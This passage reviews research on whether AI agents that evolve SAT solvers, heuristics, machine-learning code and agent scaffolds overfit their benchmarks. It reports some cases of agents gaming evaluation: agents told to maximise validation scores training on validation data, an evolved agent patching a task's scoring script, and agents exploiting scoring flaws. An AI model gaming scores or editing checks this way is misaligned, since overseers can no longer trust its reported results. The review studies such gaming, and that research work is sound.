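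The feedback agents received affected which formulas they improved the solver on. When they mainly saw the total number of solved instances, they improved it mostly on unsatisfiable formulas. Once they also saw PAR-2 and the finer timing data, they shifted towards satisfiable formulas of medium to high difficulty, where faster solutions lower the average more. Configurators similarly improve whatever their user measures.

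SATLUTION needed a lot of human help. Yu and colleagues wrote the checks, the evaluation code and an initial set of rules, including a ban on optimisations for specific instances. In an early trial of 20 cycles without those rules, seven cycles failed and eight made the solver much slower. Fully automatic operation also went poorly, so in later cycles the researchers chose the broad strategy and left the implementation to the agents. The project cost under $20,000, mostly for about 90,000 hours of processor time.

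After about 50 cycles, SATLUTION's solver was ahead of the 2025 competition winner on the 2024 instances. The agents had been scored on those instances all along, so the lead could partly reflect overfitting, and the 2025 instances are a better test.

### The result on the 2025 instances

Yu and colleagues ran their three best solvers on the 2025 competition set, along with the competition's winner and runner-up.

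| Solver | Solved on the researchers' machines | Official result |
|---|---|---|
| SATLUTION, three best versions | 347, 345, 344 | did not compete |
| AE-Kissat-MAB (winner) | 334 | 327 |
| kissat-public (runner-up) | 331 | 321 |

The winner solved seven more instances on these machines than in the competition, so the fair lead for SATLUTION is 13 instances rather than 20. SATLUTION's three solvers were ahead at nearly every point in the 5,000 seconds, most clearly between 1,000 and 4,000 seconds, so the lead does not depend on a few finishes just before the time limit.

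Yu and colleagues present this as a victory over human-designed solvers, but "human-designed" doesn't quite describe the winner, AE-Kissat-MAB. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) reports that its developers also used language models to optimise an existing solver.

### Was the choice of solvers held out too?

The 70 cycles used only 2024 instances, so the 2025 instances played no part in the search, but they may have influenced which solvers were reported. Yu and colleagues call the three solvers their best but do not explain how they picked them. The 2025 results are a clean test if they picked the three with the best 2024 scores, but are subject to selection bias if they ran many versions on the 2025 instances and reported the top three.

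The bias could be large in the worst case. The evaluation system could run two solvers per round, so there may have been well over 70 versions to choose from. Suppose 70 versions were all exactly as good as the 2025 winner, and each differed from it at random on 36 instances. The standard deviation of each version's lead would be √36 = 6 instances. If the leads were independent, the three luckiest versions would lead by about 14, 12 and 11 instances on average, slightly more than the real leads of 13, 11 and 10.

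The real bias was probably much smaller than this, even if the researchers did choose by 2025 score. Successive versions of SATLUTION share most of their code, which reduces selection bias, and 70 cycles of improvement on the 2024 instances probably brought some benefit on the 2025 ones. Yu and colleagues could settle this by reporting the 2025 result of the version with the best 2024 score, or the results of every version.

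Even with a clean choice, a lead of 13 is only moderately strong evidence. It is a little over two standard deviations in the example above, but the true figure depends on how many instances the two solvers disagreed on, which the paper does not report. The lead would be 2.6 standard deviations with 25 such instances and 1.6 with 64.

Entrants in the competition face a stricter test, because they can submit only a handful of solvers and must do so before they know which instances the organisers will use. The SAT Competition (2025) presented its results on 14 August, a few weeks before the SATLUTION paper appeared. By then, anyone could compare a new solver with the winner as often as they liked.

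### How new were the 2025 instances?

Fewer than half of the 2025 instances were new submissions, and new instances can still belong to old families. For example, *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses one group of argumentation formulas from the 2023 competition and another from 2024. The formulas in the two groups are similar in size, averaging 962 and 909 variables.

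Yu and colleagues split their 2025 results into satisfiable and unsatisfiable instances but not into families, so the evolved solvers may have gained mostly on families they had already encountered in the 2024 instances. This makes the result weaker evidence of how they perform on new kinds of problem. It doesn't make the comparison with the winner unfair, because the winner's developers could prepare on the same public instances.

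A lead of 13 is typical for recent winners over their predecessors on later years' sets. But a lead on one year's set can disappear on others, as the 2023 winner's did. SATLUTION's solvers have results from two years, only one of which was held out.

### The AI sub-tracks of 2026

In 2026 the SAT Competition introduced sub-tracks for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in its Main, Experimental, Parallel and Cloud tracks. These solvers follow the same rules as the others but compete for their own awards and cannot win the regular prizes. Teams must submit their solvers before the competition runs, so they cannot use the results to choose among versions. The main uncertainty with SATLUTION was whether this had happened.

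The competition's track descriptions and participation rules don't define "AI-generated" or "AI-tuned", and teams apparently classify their own solvers. Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues (2026) declare in *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* that nobody used AI to tune their code and that it contains no lines "generated by autonomously acting AIs". That wording seems to allow code that a programmer wrote with an AI assistant. A broad definition would have made AE-Kissat-MAB ineligible for the regular prize it won a year earlier.

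Conventional entries won the regular prizes. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a post by SAtRes, the research group behind Mallob, reports that satsuma-iter+kissat won the Main Track with 276 solved instances and Mallob won the Parallel Track with 300.

At least two AI teams have announced wins, but neither gives enough detail to judge the size of its lead. Green and colleagues write that a solver they assembled from over a hundred agent-written programs won "the SAT track". They probably mean the satisfiable category of an AI sub-track, since satsuma-iter+kissat won the regular Main Track and the competition also ranks solvers separately on satisfiable and unsatisfiable instances.

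The other win went to a team from Huawei and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, for satisfiable instances in the parallel AI sub-track. *LLM For Algorithm Design* (机器之心, 2026), a promotional article in Chinese, says that an AI-tuned solver had to outperform the best non-AI solver to receive an award. If so, the team's solver beat every non-AI solver on satisfiable instances that the team could not have used to select it, which would be stronger evidence than SATLUTION's result. However, the SAT Competition's description of the sub-tracks does not include this condition, and the article does not give the number of instances solved.

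### A separate solver for each family

Green and colleagues asked an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write a separate solver from scratch for each of 189 instance families, drawn from more than 20 years of competition submissions. They call these programs "hyperspecialists".

The agent received 80% of a family's instances for training. Whenever it submitted a solver, a separate server ran the solver on both the training instances and the held-out 20%, but returned only the training results. The agent saw neither the held-out instances nor their scores, so it could not adapt its code to them.

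On 64% of the families, the specialist matched or beat a "virtual best solver", a hypothetical solver that always uses the best of four past competition winners. Specialists outperformed general-purpose solvers by a factor of 12 on average, or 5 when the time to check answers is included. Writing a specialist took about an hour and a half and cost $37.

Many of the specialists gain their speed by recovering the original problem from its SAT encoding. One recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard, works out the size of the board, and shows by counting that the rooks cannot fit. Tuning also worked very well on the N-Rooks family, but the configurator could only adjust how the solver Clasp searched, while the agent replaced the search with this short counting argument.

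A specialist like this can be useless on any other type of formula, and Green and colleagues accept that trade-off. They need to show that it works on new formulas from its own family, which they test by holding out a fifth of the instances. Checking the answers also limits the harm from a badly chosen specialist, which may waste time on an unfamiliar formula, but its wrong answers will be rejected.

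The competition entry combined more than a hundred specialist solvers and was tested on instances its developers had not seen. Its win suggests that the combination worked, though many of the 2026 instances may have come from families that one of the specialists already covered. The entry also exposes a gap in the SAT Competition's rules, which ban portfolios except when the entrants wrote all the parts themselves. That exemption mattered less when one team would have needed many years to write a hundred solvers.

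### Rewriting a few heuristics

Earlier systems gave the language model much less freedom. *AutoSAT* (Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts from EasySAT, a small solver, and has a language model rewrite selected heuristics, such as the rule for when to restart. AutoSAT keeps a new version if it scores better. Its solvers beat the old solver MiniSat and its tuned versions on 12 of 19 datasets, and beat Kissat, a much stronger modern solver, and its tuned versions on 4.

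The follow-up, AutoModSAT, starts from a stronger solver, ModSAT, and lets the model rewrite seven of its heuristics. Sun, Ye and colleagues ran it on each of 11 datasets, allowing 50 requests for new code per dataset. The resulting solvers improved PAR-2 by over 40% compared with ModSAT, and by over 30% on average compared with Kissat and another leading solver, CaDiCaL. They also had the best PAR-2 on 8 of the 11 datasets after the researchers tuned the competing solvers with the configurator SMAC.

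There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. SMAC could try only 50 settings per solver, which is few when there are many parameters to set. The datasets are also small. Sun, Ye and colleagues excluded families with fewer than 20 instances because of the risk of overfitting, but five of the remaining datasets have exactly 20, and Eggensperger and colleagues suggest 50 for a uniform family. With 20 instances and a 5,000-second limit, solving one more formula can improve the average by up to 500 seconds.

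Rewriting only selected heuristics limited AutoModSAT on one dataset, a family of puzzle formulas called Zamkeller, where tuned Kissat was far better. Most of tuned Kissat's improvement over default Kissat came from turning off two preprocessing steps, `eliminate` and `simplify`. AutoModSAT could not turn them off because neither was among its seven heuristics.

Sun, Ye and colleagues also report that the finished solvers generalised well to new instances from the same domain but had difficulty with other domains. Tuned parameters show the same pattern. One evolved restart rule, for example, contains several constants chosen by the language model. It restarts fully when recent conflicts look more than 1.2 times as complex as the longer-term average, a threshold that may suit one family of instances but not another. The researchers advise caution about such constants because they have no clear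 justification.

### Families that the search never saw

*DaSAThco* (Chen and Li, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by keeping several sets of heuristics and choosing one for each new instance. Chen and Li first describe three broad types of formula, such as very large ones or ones with many clauses per variable. A language model then writes heuristics for each type, again for EasySAT. The system keeps the six best combinations and groups the training instances by which combination solved them best. For a new instance, it computes 21 simple features, finds the group whose average features are closest, and uses that group's heuristics.

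Chen and Li trained the system on a mixture of instances and then tested it on six families. Some instances from the first three families had been in the training mixture. The other three families were completely new. For comparison, they also ran AutoSAT on the same mixture, so that it had to find one set of heuristics for everything. These are the numbers of instances solved within 1,000 seconds:

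| Family | Seen in training? | Instances | EasySAT | AutoSAT | DaSAThco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinsGrid | partly | 52 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| LangFord | partly | 64 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| PRP | partly | 144 | 3 | 15 | 20 |
| CNP | no | 50 | 38 | 39 | 41 |
| Zamkeller | no | 48 | 30 | 32 | 35 |
| KnightTour | no | 22 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In these tests, DaSAThco's gains over EasySAT did not disappear on new instance families. DaSAThco solved 28 more of the 260 instances from partly familiar families (11%) and 10 more of the 120 from new ones (8%). Its PAR-2 score improved by 5% to 12% on the partly familiar families and by 7%, 7% and 26% on the new ones.

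AutoSAT's single set of heuristics transferred less well. It solved four more of the 120 new instances than EasySAT, the solver it started from, but its PAR-2 score on CNP was about 3% worse. This fits the idea that using one compromise set of heuristics for all families offers less room for improvement than choosing heuristics for each instance.

DaSAThco leads AutoSAT by only two, three and one instances on the three new families. All six comparisons in the table favour DaSAThco, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but a rerun with other random seeds could easily change any one of them.

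Chen and Li also tested replacing the per-instance choice with the single best combination from training. This solved 32 Zamkeller instances instead of 35. The number solved and the PAR-2 score are identical to AutoSAT's on both Zamkeller and CoinsGrid, so the experiment may repeat the AutoSAT comparison instead of adding independent evidence for per-instance selection.

The baseline, EasySAT, is also weak because it is deliberately simple, and Chen and Li did not compare their solver with Kissat. An improvement to a simple solver can generalise because it adds something that good solvers already have. SATLUTION's starting point left much less room for such gains.

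### Thousands of proposals for a mature solver

*Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that again tuned a solver's options, but with agents choosing them. The solver was cvc5, a leading solver for formulas that combine logic with theories such as arithmetic. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took turns reading its source code and the results of earlier experiments, then proposing changes to its options. A fixed program tested each proposal on a full group of training problems and kept or rejected it. The agents made 4,545 proposals over nine weeks.

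With so many comparisons on the same problems, selection bias is an obvious risk. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the final configurations on competition problems outside the training set, with a limit of 24 seconds per problem:

| Competition year | Divisions improved | Average gain in problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 of 13 | 7.8% |
| 2025 | 8 of 13 | 6.8% |

The biggest highlighted gain was in nonlinear integer arithmetic, where the tuned solver solved 640 of the 2026 test problems and the official version solved 481.

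The large training set of 15,252 problems helps explain why so much searching did not lead to overfitting. The rules also barred configurations from choosing options by a problem's name, family or expected answer. But the 2026 training problems were an essentially random 30% of those available, so the test problems came from the same families. The experiment shows that the gains carried over to new problems from known sources, but it did not test problems from new sources.

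The baseline is also uncertain, because the official version's numbers come from the competition's records, while the tuned solver ran on the researchers' own machines. SATLUTION's rivals solved 2% to 3% more instances just from running on different hardware, so hardware could also account for some of the tuned solver's average gain of 7% or 8%. It is unlikely to explain the increase of a third in nonlinear arithmetic, or why several divisions did not improve at all.

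Wang and colleagues also compared the tuned solver with all the competition's participants. It solved the most floating-point problems in 2026, 6,234 against 6,220 for the best participant. This comparison includes training problems, so a lead of 14 is weak evidence that the tuned solver would win on new ones.

### Evolved heuristics for bin packing

Bin packing gives a clearer example of heuristics that work well on one type of instance and poorly on others. The task is to pack items of different sizes into as few equal-sized bins as possible. In the online version, the program must place each item before seeing the next. A classic rule called best fit puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it.

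Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in late 2023, used a language model to evolve better bin-packing rules. On held-out instances with 5,000 items, whose sizes followed a Weibull distribution, best fit used 3.98% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while the evolved rule used only 0.68% more. With 100,000 items from the same distribution, the excess was 3.79% for best fit and 0.03% for the evolved rule. The evolved rule therefore worked well on new and much larger instances, although it had been trained only on instances with 5,000 items.

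The evolved rule uses an almost full bin only if the item fits very tightly. Otherwise it prefers a bin that will still have plenty of space afterwards, which avoids small gaps that no later item can fill. This helps if enough suitable items arrive later to fill the remaining space, which may not happen with a short sequence or different item sizes. On a standard collection of instances with only 120 items, a separately evolved rule reduced the excess much less, from 5.81% to 5.30%.

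In 2025, Sim, Renau and Hart tested several heuristics evolved by language models on a much broader collection of bin-packing benchmarks, and compared them with simple rules such as best fit. Most of the evolved heuristics did not generalise well across the collection, while the simple rules did. They also searched for instances on which each heuristic beat the others, and found that many of the evolved ones were good only in small regions of the space of possible instances.

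These findings do not contradict FunSearch's results. A company whose items always follow the same distribution could benefit from a rule evolved for that distribution. But the published comparisons often covered only a few datasets of one type, so a reader could easily mistake a specialised rule for a better general method. Sim, Renau and Hart argue that users should weigh the benefit of such narrow heuristics against the considerable cost of evolving them.

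### Contests with hidden tests

Programming contests are tests that an agent's developers do not design. In algorithm contests, one of two kinds run by the Japanese site AtCoder, a program must give correct answers to hidden test cases within a time limit. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system solved all five problems at the 2026 World Tour Finals, in an exhibition match against the human finalists. This is strong evidence that AI systems can write correct algorithms for new problems. It is weaker evidence about overfitting, because the programs either pass or fail and there is no score to improve gradually.

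Entrants in AtCoder's heuristic contests do work closer to a configurator's. The problems are too hard to solve perfectly, so entrants spend several hours writing and improving programs that find the best solutions they can. In December 2025, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won a four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest with about 800 entrants. A few months earlier, an OpenAI model had come second to a human in the ten-hour heuristic final.

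An agent in such a contest has little opportunity to overfit. The problem is new, the official test cases are hidden, and entrants can make only a limited number of submissions. They also know exactly how the test cases are generated, so they can produce thousands of practice instances from the same distribution. If a heuristic does well on one set only by luck, the agent can find out by testing it on another.

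SAT developers rarely have this advantage, because many of their instances come from real circuits and programs, and no generator could supply more. The contest's main limitation as evidence is that its practice and test cases follow the same known distribution. A win therefore cannot show how the program would perform if the distribution changed, as it did when the bin-packing heuristics failed.

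## Do agents that improve machine-learning code overfit their benchmarks?

Agents that improve machine-learning code usually overfit only mildly if the validation set has thousands of examples, the agents see only their scores on it, and the new data come from the same source. Results are mixed when agents improve another agent's scaffold using a small set of tasks. One experiment found no average gain on unseen tasks, while two others found clear gains.

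Some of this work tries to explain why years of reuse led to so little overfitting on ImageNet and other vision benchmarks. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu test the idea that successful strategies are short. A strategy that can be passed on in a few words cannot contain much information about the particular test examples.

### A strategy in 32 tokens

The researchers gave an agent running Claude Opus a basic training script for each of eight datasets. The tasks included classifying images, predicting incomes from census data and training a small language model. The agent edited the script, trained a model and saw its validation score, up to several hundred times. It never saw the validation examples themselves. Most tasks had between 5,000 and 50,000 of them, and the researchers measured the real result on a held-out set of the same size.

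Validation and held-out scores stayed close on all eight datasets. To see how much the strategies depended on the validation data, the researchers used the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory. Each time the first agent set a new record, they did the following:

1. A second agent read the record of the search and summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
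2. Other agents checked the summary for gaps and ambiguities, and the second agent could revise it.
3. A fresh agent received only the summary and the training data, wrote its own code and trained a model.
4. The researchers compared that model's validation score with the original record.

One summary for the language-modelling task begins "12L 768 6h128 rope rmsn nobias". An expert would recognize this as a 12-layer network, its width and several standard design choices.

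With a 32-token summary, the fresh agent beat the original score or came within 5% of it in 38 of 41 cases, and the total was the same with 64 tokens. An agent with a blank summary did only about as well as the first agent's first attempt, so the summaries carried useful information. In one language-modelling run, the strategy departed from the default settings in about 30 ways. Performance held up with a 16-token summary but dropped sharply with 8 tokens.

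The 5% margin is fairly generous. If the original model has an accuracy of 94%, a copy with 89.3% counts as a match. The experiment therefore shows that most of each strategy fits into a short message, but it could miss a few points of overfitting. The close match between validation and held-out scores is better evidence that there was little overfitting.

### Why short descriptions limit overfitting

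Bertran, Roth and Wu apply the earlier union bound to every possible summary, rather than to every candidate that a search might return. Giving each summary to the fresh agent, with its training data and random choices fixed in advance, would produce an enormous list of models that does not depend on the validation examples. However the first agent arrived at its summary, the resulting model is on the list, so a bound that covers the whole list also covers that model.

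With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are at most V^(B+1) summaries of up to B tokens. For n validation examples, scores between 0 and 1, and an acceptable risk δ, the largest error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+1)\ln V + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the risk is 5%. For 32-token summaries, the limit is about 6 percentage points with 50,000 validation examples and 20 points with 5,000. With 400 examples it is 69 points, too large to be useful.

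These limits are far larger than the gaps in the experiment, partly because the formula treats meaningless strings of tokens as just as likely as sensible summaries. The researchers suggest that a language model could provide a better measure by assigning a probability to each summary. Short descriptions don't rule out luck, because a favourable random seed takes only a token or two to write down.

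The guarantee covers the fresh agent's model but not the original one. It assumes that the fresh agent has no information about the validation examples beyond the summary. For several datasets, the researchers made the validation and held-out sets by splitting a standard public test set in half. Claude's training data presumably includes years of published work that used those test sets. Any resulting inflation would raise the scores on both halves equally and leave no gap. However, the two scores also stayed close on a dataset of synthetic gene-expression data.

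### One bit per experiment

Bertran, Roth and Wu also limited what the agent could learn during the search by using a version of Blum and Hardt's Ladder that reveals no scores. After each experiment, the agent learns only whether the new model beat the best one so far, which is one bit of information.

For the guarantee, the researchers decided in advance to allow at most 50 experiments and to stop after the seventh record. They could then count the possible histories:

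1. The first model always sets a record because there is nothing to beat. There is only one possible history at this point.
2. The second record can come at any of the 49 later experiments, which gives 49 possible histories.
3. By the seventh record, six of the 49 later experiments have set records. There are about 14 million ways to choose those six.

As with the REUSE method, each history leads to exactly one model once the training data and random choices are fixed. Write N for the number of histories at record j. If the seven records share the 5% risk equally, the largest error at that record is

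$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}, \qquad N_j = \binom{49}{j-1}, \qquad \delta_j = \frac{0.05}{7}.$$

For 5,000 validation examples, the interval is ±2.4 percentage points at the first record and ±4.7 at the seventh. The width only about doubles as the number of histories grows from one to 14 million, because the formula uses the logarithm of that number. With no limit on the number of records, there would be 2⁴⁹ histories, and a single interval covering all of them would be ±6.1 points.

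This guarantee covers the searching agent's own models, unlike the one for summaries. A formula that is tighter for accuracies far from 50% gave intervals with half-widths of about 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points on the five classification datasets. Validation and held-out accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points. When a late model's interval lies entirely above an early model's, the late model is almost certainly better.

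On the held-out data for all eight datasets, agents given one-bit (yes-or-no) feedback did as well as or slightly better than agents given full scores, across three runs per dataset. The researchers conclude that the agents mostly chose between strategies that differed enough for a yes or no to be sufficient.

### When agents can see the validation data

The same agents overfitted badly in a test designed to make them do so. The researchers told them to maximise validation performance at all costs and let them see the validation examples and labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one.

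The agents used the validation data for training. Some fine-tuned their models on it, others mixed it into the training set, and in two tasks they switched to training on it alone. A fresh agent with a 128-token summary had no validation data, so it could not do this. Its score was more than 5% below the original validation score in all 38 overfitted cases and in 6 of the other 64.

The figure of 38 doesn't isolate the effect of the aggressive instructions, because for several datasets the researchers also made overfitting easier in other ways. For example, they cut the validation set for the image benchmark CIFAR-10 from 5,000 examples to 200 and gave wrong labels to 10% of its training and validation examples. But in three tasks they changed only the instructions and the access to data, and the agents still trained on the validation examples.

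### The gap across six research agents

Most agent loops fall between these extremes, since the agent sees full scores but not the validation examples. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, compared six research agents of this kind on 18 machine-learning tasks, such as continual learning and protecting private data. All six used the same language model, GPT-5.4, and had 100 experiments per run. The researchers then ran the version with the best validation score on a hidden test set. Over three runs per task, the averages were as follows, where 1 is the full range of a task's score:

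| Agent | Improvement on test set | Gap between validation and test improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| autoresearch | 0.192 | 0.033 |
| AIDE | 0.178 | 0.027 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.151 | 0.045 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| AIRA | 0.132 | 0.040 |

The average gap was between 13% and 30% of the average test improvement. It was 17% for Karpathy's *autoresearch*.

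The gap is an absolute difference, so a run that did better on the test set than in validation increases it just as an overfitted run does. Average score inflation was therefore probably smaller than the table suggests. But Zou and colleagues count a test result below the baseline as zero improvement, which hides any cases where the agent made the code worse. Even so, gains averaging 13 to 19 points on a 100-point scale are hard to explain by overfitting.

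### Scaffolds tuned on a few dozen tasks

Agents can also improve the scaffold around a language model by rewriting its prompts, tools and control code. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier studies of this approach used the same benchmark tasks to search for better scaffolds and to report the results.

They tested one such method on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent must complete by typing commands into a terminal. The search used 45 tasks, another 10 decided which scaffold to keep, and the remaining 34 provided the final test. These are the percentages of test tasks solved:

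| Model | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% |

Each figure comes from two runs on 34 tasks, or 68 attempts, so the changes for the first and third models amount to about one attempt each. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to severe overfitting, but the average rose only from 67.6% to 69.7% even when they searched and tested on all 89 tasks. The search also had a budget of only five rounds, so it may have failed to find a better scaffold.

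The experiment could also have missed a real gain of 2 or 3 points. If each attempt independently had a 63% chance of success, the difference between two averages of 204 attempts would have a standard error of almost 5 points. Running both scaffolds on the same tasks reduces this noise, but may not reduce it enough to detect such a small gain.

Spending the same computing budget on extra attempts worked better than evolving the scaffold. Without access to the tasks' tests, letting the model choose the best of five attempts solved 72.3% of the 89 tasks on average, while evolving a scaffold solved 67.4%. A study that reports a gain from scaffold evolution therefore needs to compare it with what the original agent could do with the same budget.

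*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) compared three optimisers on even fewer tasks. Each had 200 attempts to improve the same agent on 12 hard Terminal-Bench tasks. The researchers then tested the resulting agents on those tasks and 10 new ones. In a second round, the optimisers got another 200 attempts and could use all 22 tasks.

The published "transfer" score covers all 22 tasks, including the 12 from the search. Since the agents tried each task twice, the percentages can be converted back into numbers of successful attempts:

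| Agent | 12 search tasks (of 24) | 10 new tasks (of 20) | All 22 tasks after second round (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 10 | 25 (no second round) |
| GEPA | 17 | 7 | 32 |
| Meta Harness | 16 | 14 | 26 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 13 | 34 |

GEPA improved on the tasks it searched on but got worse on the new ones. It can change only the prompt, which grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round and included lessons about particular tasks. Meta Harness made more general repairs, such as detecting better when a command has finished and handling malformed tool calls better. It gained only one success on the search tasks but four on the new ones.

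RELAI-VCL rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already solve. The researchers, whose company makes RELAI-VCL, suggest that this rule filters out narrow fixes. RELAI-VCL had the highest transfer score, 72.7%, but on the 10 new tasks alone it scored slightly lower than Meta Harness, which has no such rule. So the experiment is weak evidence that the rule made the changes transfer.

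With only 20 attempts on the new tasks, most of these differences could be luck. The second round is even harder to interpret because no new tasks remained to test on. GEPA's recovery to 32 successes might come from a better agent or just from another 92 lines of lessons about the test tasks.

### Lessons that repair one failure

Self-evolving agents write themselves notes, instructions or new control code as they work, while the underlying model stays the same. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three such systems with ten language models on tasks that included simulated household chores and online shopping. For each model, the researchers chose tasks it had failed three times in a row, and the system could learn only from its failed attempts.

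Agents solved some of these tasks when they tried again after writing down a lesson, though some retries could have succeeded by luck. On separate tasks, the lessons helped little and sometimes made performance worse. Extending the process to 800 household tasks did not produce steady improvement.

Lucky scores probably weren't the cause, because the researchers hid the official results from the agents. Many of the lessons were wrong. In a manual review of one system's notes on household tasks, 46.5% of updates blamed the wrong cause or overlooked the real one. Others were too broad. For instance, "go back before a new search" became an instruction to go back from every results page.

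But removing the incorrect lessons did not solve the problem. In five comparisons, agents that kept only verified lessons did slightly better on the original tasks. On new tasks, they did no better than agents without any lessons in four of the five comparisons. Zhao and colleagues found that even correct lessons remained tied to the steps and conditions of the original task.

Showing the agents the official results brought only limited gains on new tasks. Learning from successful attempts helped more, perhaps because a successful attempt shows the whole procedure, while a correction covers only the step that went wrong. The main experiment deliberately withheld the most useful kind of experience, so these results do not show that self-evolving agents fail in general.

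### Agents that also improved on new problems

Two other studies from 2026 found that evolved agents did better on problems they had not seen. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system in which one agent rewrites another's code. Each rewritten agent tries to improve programs on a set of research tasks with a fixed budget. It sees the tasks' public scores but not their private scores. AIDE² keeps a rewrite if it raises the average private score.

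The private scores are held out from the agent doing the tasks but not from the loop that rewrites it. After 99 attempted rewrites, the best average had risen from 0.703 to 0.778, which is the best of many noisy results. The researchers therefore ran the original agent and two of its successors, versions 47 and 85, on four benchmarks that had played no part in the search:

- ALE-Bench, based on AtCoder's heuristic programming contests
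- MLE-Bench, based on machine-learning competitions from Kaggle
- FML-bench, the collection of research tasks described above
- a weather-forecasting task based on WeatherBench 2

Both successors beat the original agent on all four benchmarks. Version 85, the final one, also matched or beat the human-designed agent that the researchers' company, Weco AI, had developed over two years. The first three benchmarks contain the same broad kinds of work as the selection tasks, but the fourth, weather forecasting, was new. There, both successors found the same kind of improvement in all three runs, while the original agent and the human-designed one each found a comparable improvement in at most one run.

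The changes give some reason to expect this. The original agent always worked on its highest-scoring program and put its entire history into every prompt. Version 85 divided its effort among five strategies and read a short summary instead, which made its prompts about 7 times shorter on MLE-Bench and 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench. Shorter prompts leave more of a fixed budget for experiments, and that saving is not specific to the selection tasks.

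Other changes were less useful outside the search. Version 85 contains a patch for one task's scoring script, which failed every test case if a single case crashed. The patch can raise the agent's average on the selection tasks but cannot help on other benchmarks. Version 85 also has a rule meant to stop the agent from choosing programs that scored well by luck. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the held-out runs, it never changed which program the agent chose.

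Version 47 did better than the later version 85 on MLE-Bench and the weather task, despite its lower score in the search. The last rewrites may have slightly overfitted the selection tasks, or the difference may be noise. All three tested versions came from one run, which accepted seven rewrites, while two other runs accepted two and four. On a separate set of tasks, the successors exploited flaws in the scoring less often than the original.

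*Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (Borthwick, 2026) used far fewer examples. Its RoboPhD system evolved programs that call language models to solve problems from two benchmarks, DS-1000 for data-science code and PaperFindingBench for literature searches. The system had 100 training examples from DS-1000, with 900 held out, and 66 from PaperFindingBench, with 267 held out.

In each round, RoboPhD compared three programs on a random batch of 20 or 14 training examples. A Claude model then read the programs, their results and the correct answers, and wrote a new program. A rating system like the one used in chess combined the comparisons from all rounds to choose the final program.

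Borthwick measured held-out scores at five stages in each of four runs, and the score rose from each stage to the next. The best program for PaperFindingBench had a held-out score of 0.501, compared with 0.433 for the best hand-built system, and cost 35% less to run.

Steadily rising held-out scores are good evidence against overtuning, since the search did not replace better programs with worse ones between these stages. The held-out scores don't show how much the training scores exaggerated the gains. The programs also spent more on language models at every step, which may have hidden some overfitting.

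The instructions repeatedly told the Claude model that the goal was to do well on unseen problems. In its notes on one round, the model wrote that it was deliberately not adding a special case for a quirk of one training problem. Borthwick argues that this is an advantage over conventional optimisers, which cannot take into account that their test examples represent a wider set of problems. But every run included these instructions, so the results cannot show how much the wording helped.

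### Why do the studies disagree?

The size of the test set is probably the biggest difference. A success rate measured on 5,000 examples has a standard error of at most 0.7 percentage points. With one attempt per task, that maximum rises to about 7 points for 45 tasks and 14 points for 12 tasks. A search on 45 tasks cannot reliably distinguish a 3-point improvement from luck, so it will often keep a useless change or discard a useful one.

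The one-bit ladder would still give wide intervals on such a small benchmark. With the same settings as before, the interval for 45 independent tasks would be ±25 points at the first record and ±50 at the seventh. For 400 independent instances, as many as in a typical SAT Competition, it would be ±8 and ±17 points.

RoboPhD shows that agents can find real improvements even with a small training set. Its starting programs made only one or two calls to a cheap model for each problem, which left room for improvements large enough to distinguish from noise.

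The amount of feedback limits how badly a search can overfit. An agent that sees only scores can learn about the validation examples only gradually, whereas one that sees the answers can store them in its program or train on them. But RoboPhD's Claude model saw all the correct answers and still wrote programs that worked on new problems. Overfitting also depends on how the agent uses the answers, and may depend on what its instructions reward.

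The length of the winning change matters in a similar way. A strategy that fits into 32 tokens has little room for facts about individual tests, while GEPA's 103-line prompt had plenty. But a long program isn't necessarily overfitted. RoboPhD's best literature-search program has 1,811 lines, and much of a program like that may be routine code that another agent could reproduce from a short description, which isn't possible for a list of answers to particular test questions.

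Bertran, Roth and Wu's results may not fully apply to other kinds of algorithm research. Their agents mostly combined existing techniques that Claude could identify from a few abbreviations. A newly invented solver heuristic might need a much longer description, which would weaken the guarantee.

The new tests also differ in how closely they resemble the old ones. Both Borthwick and Bertran, Roth and Wu split a single collection of similar examples. Terminal-Bench tasks also come from one benchmark, but recovering a password has little in common with designing a DNA assembly, so a lesson about one task is unlikely to help with the next. AIDE² was tested on the problems least like the old ones and still improved, probably because its main changes were to how it searches and manages a long history, which matter in almost any research task.

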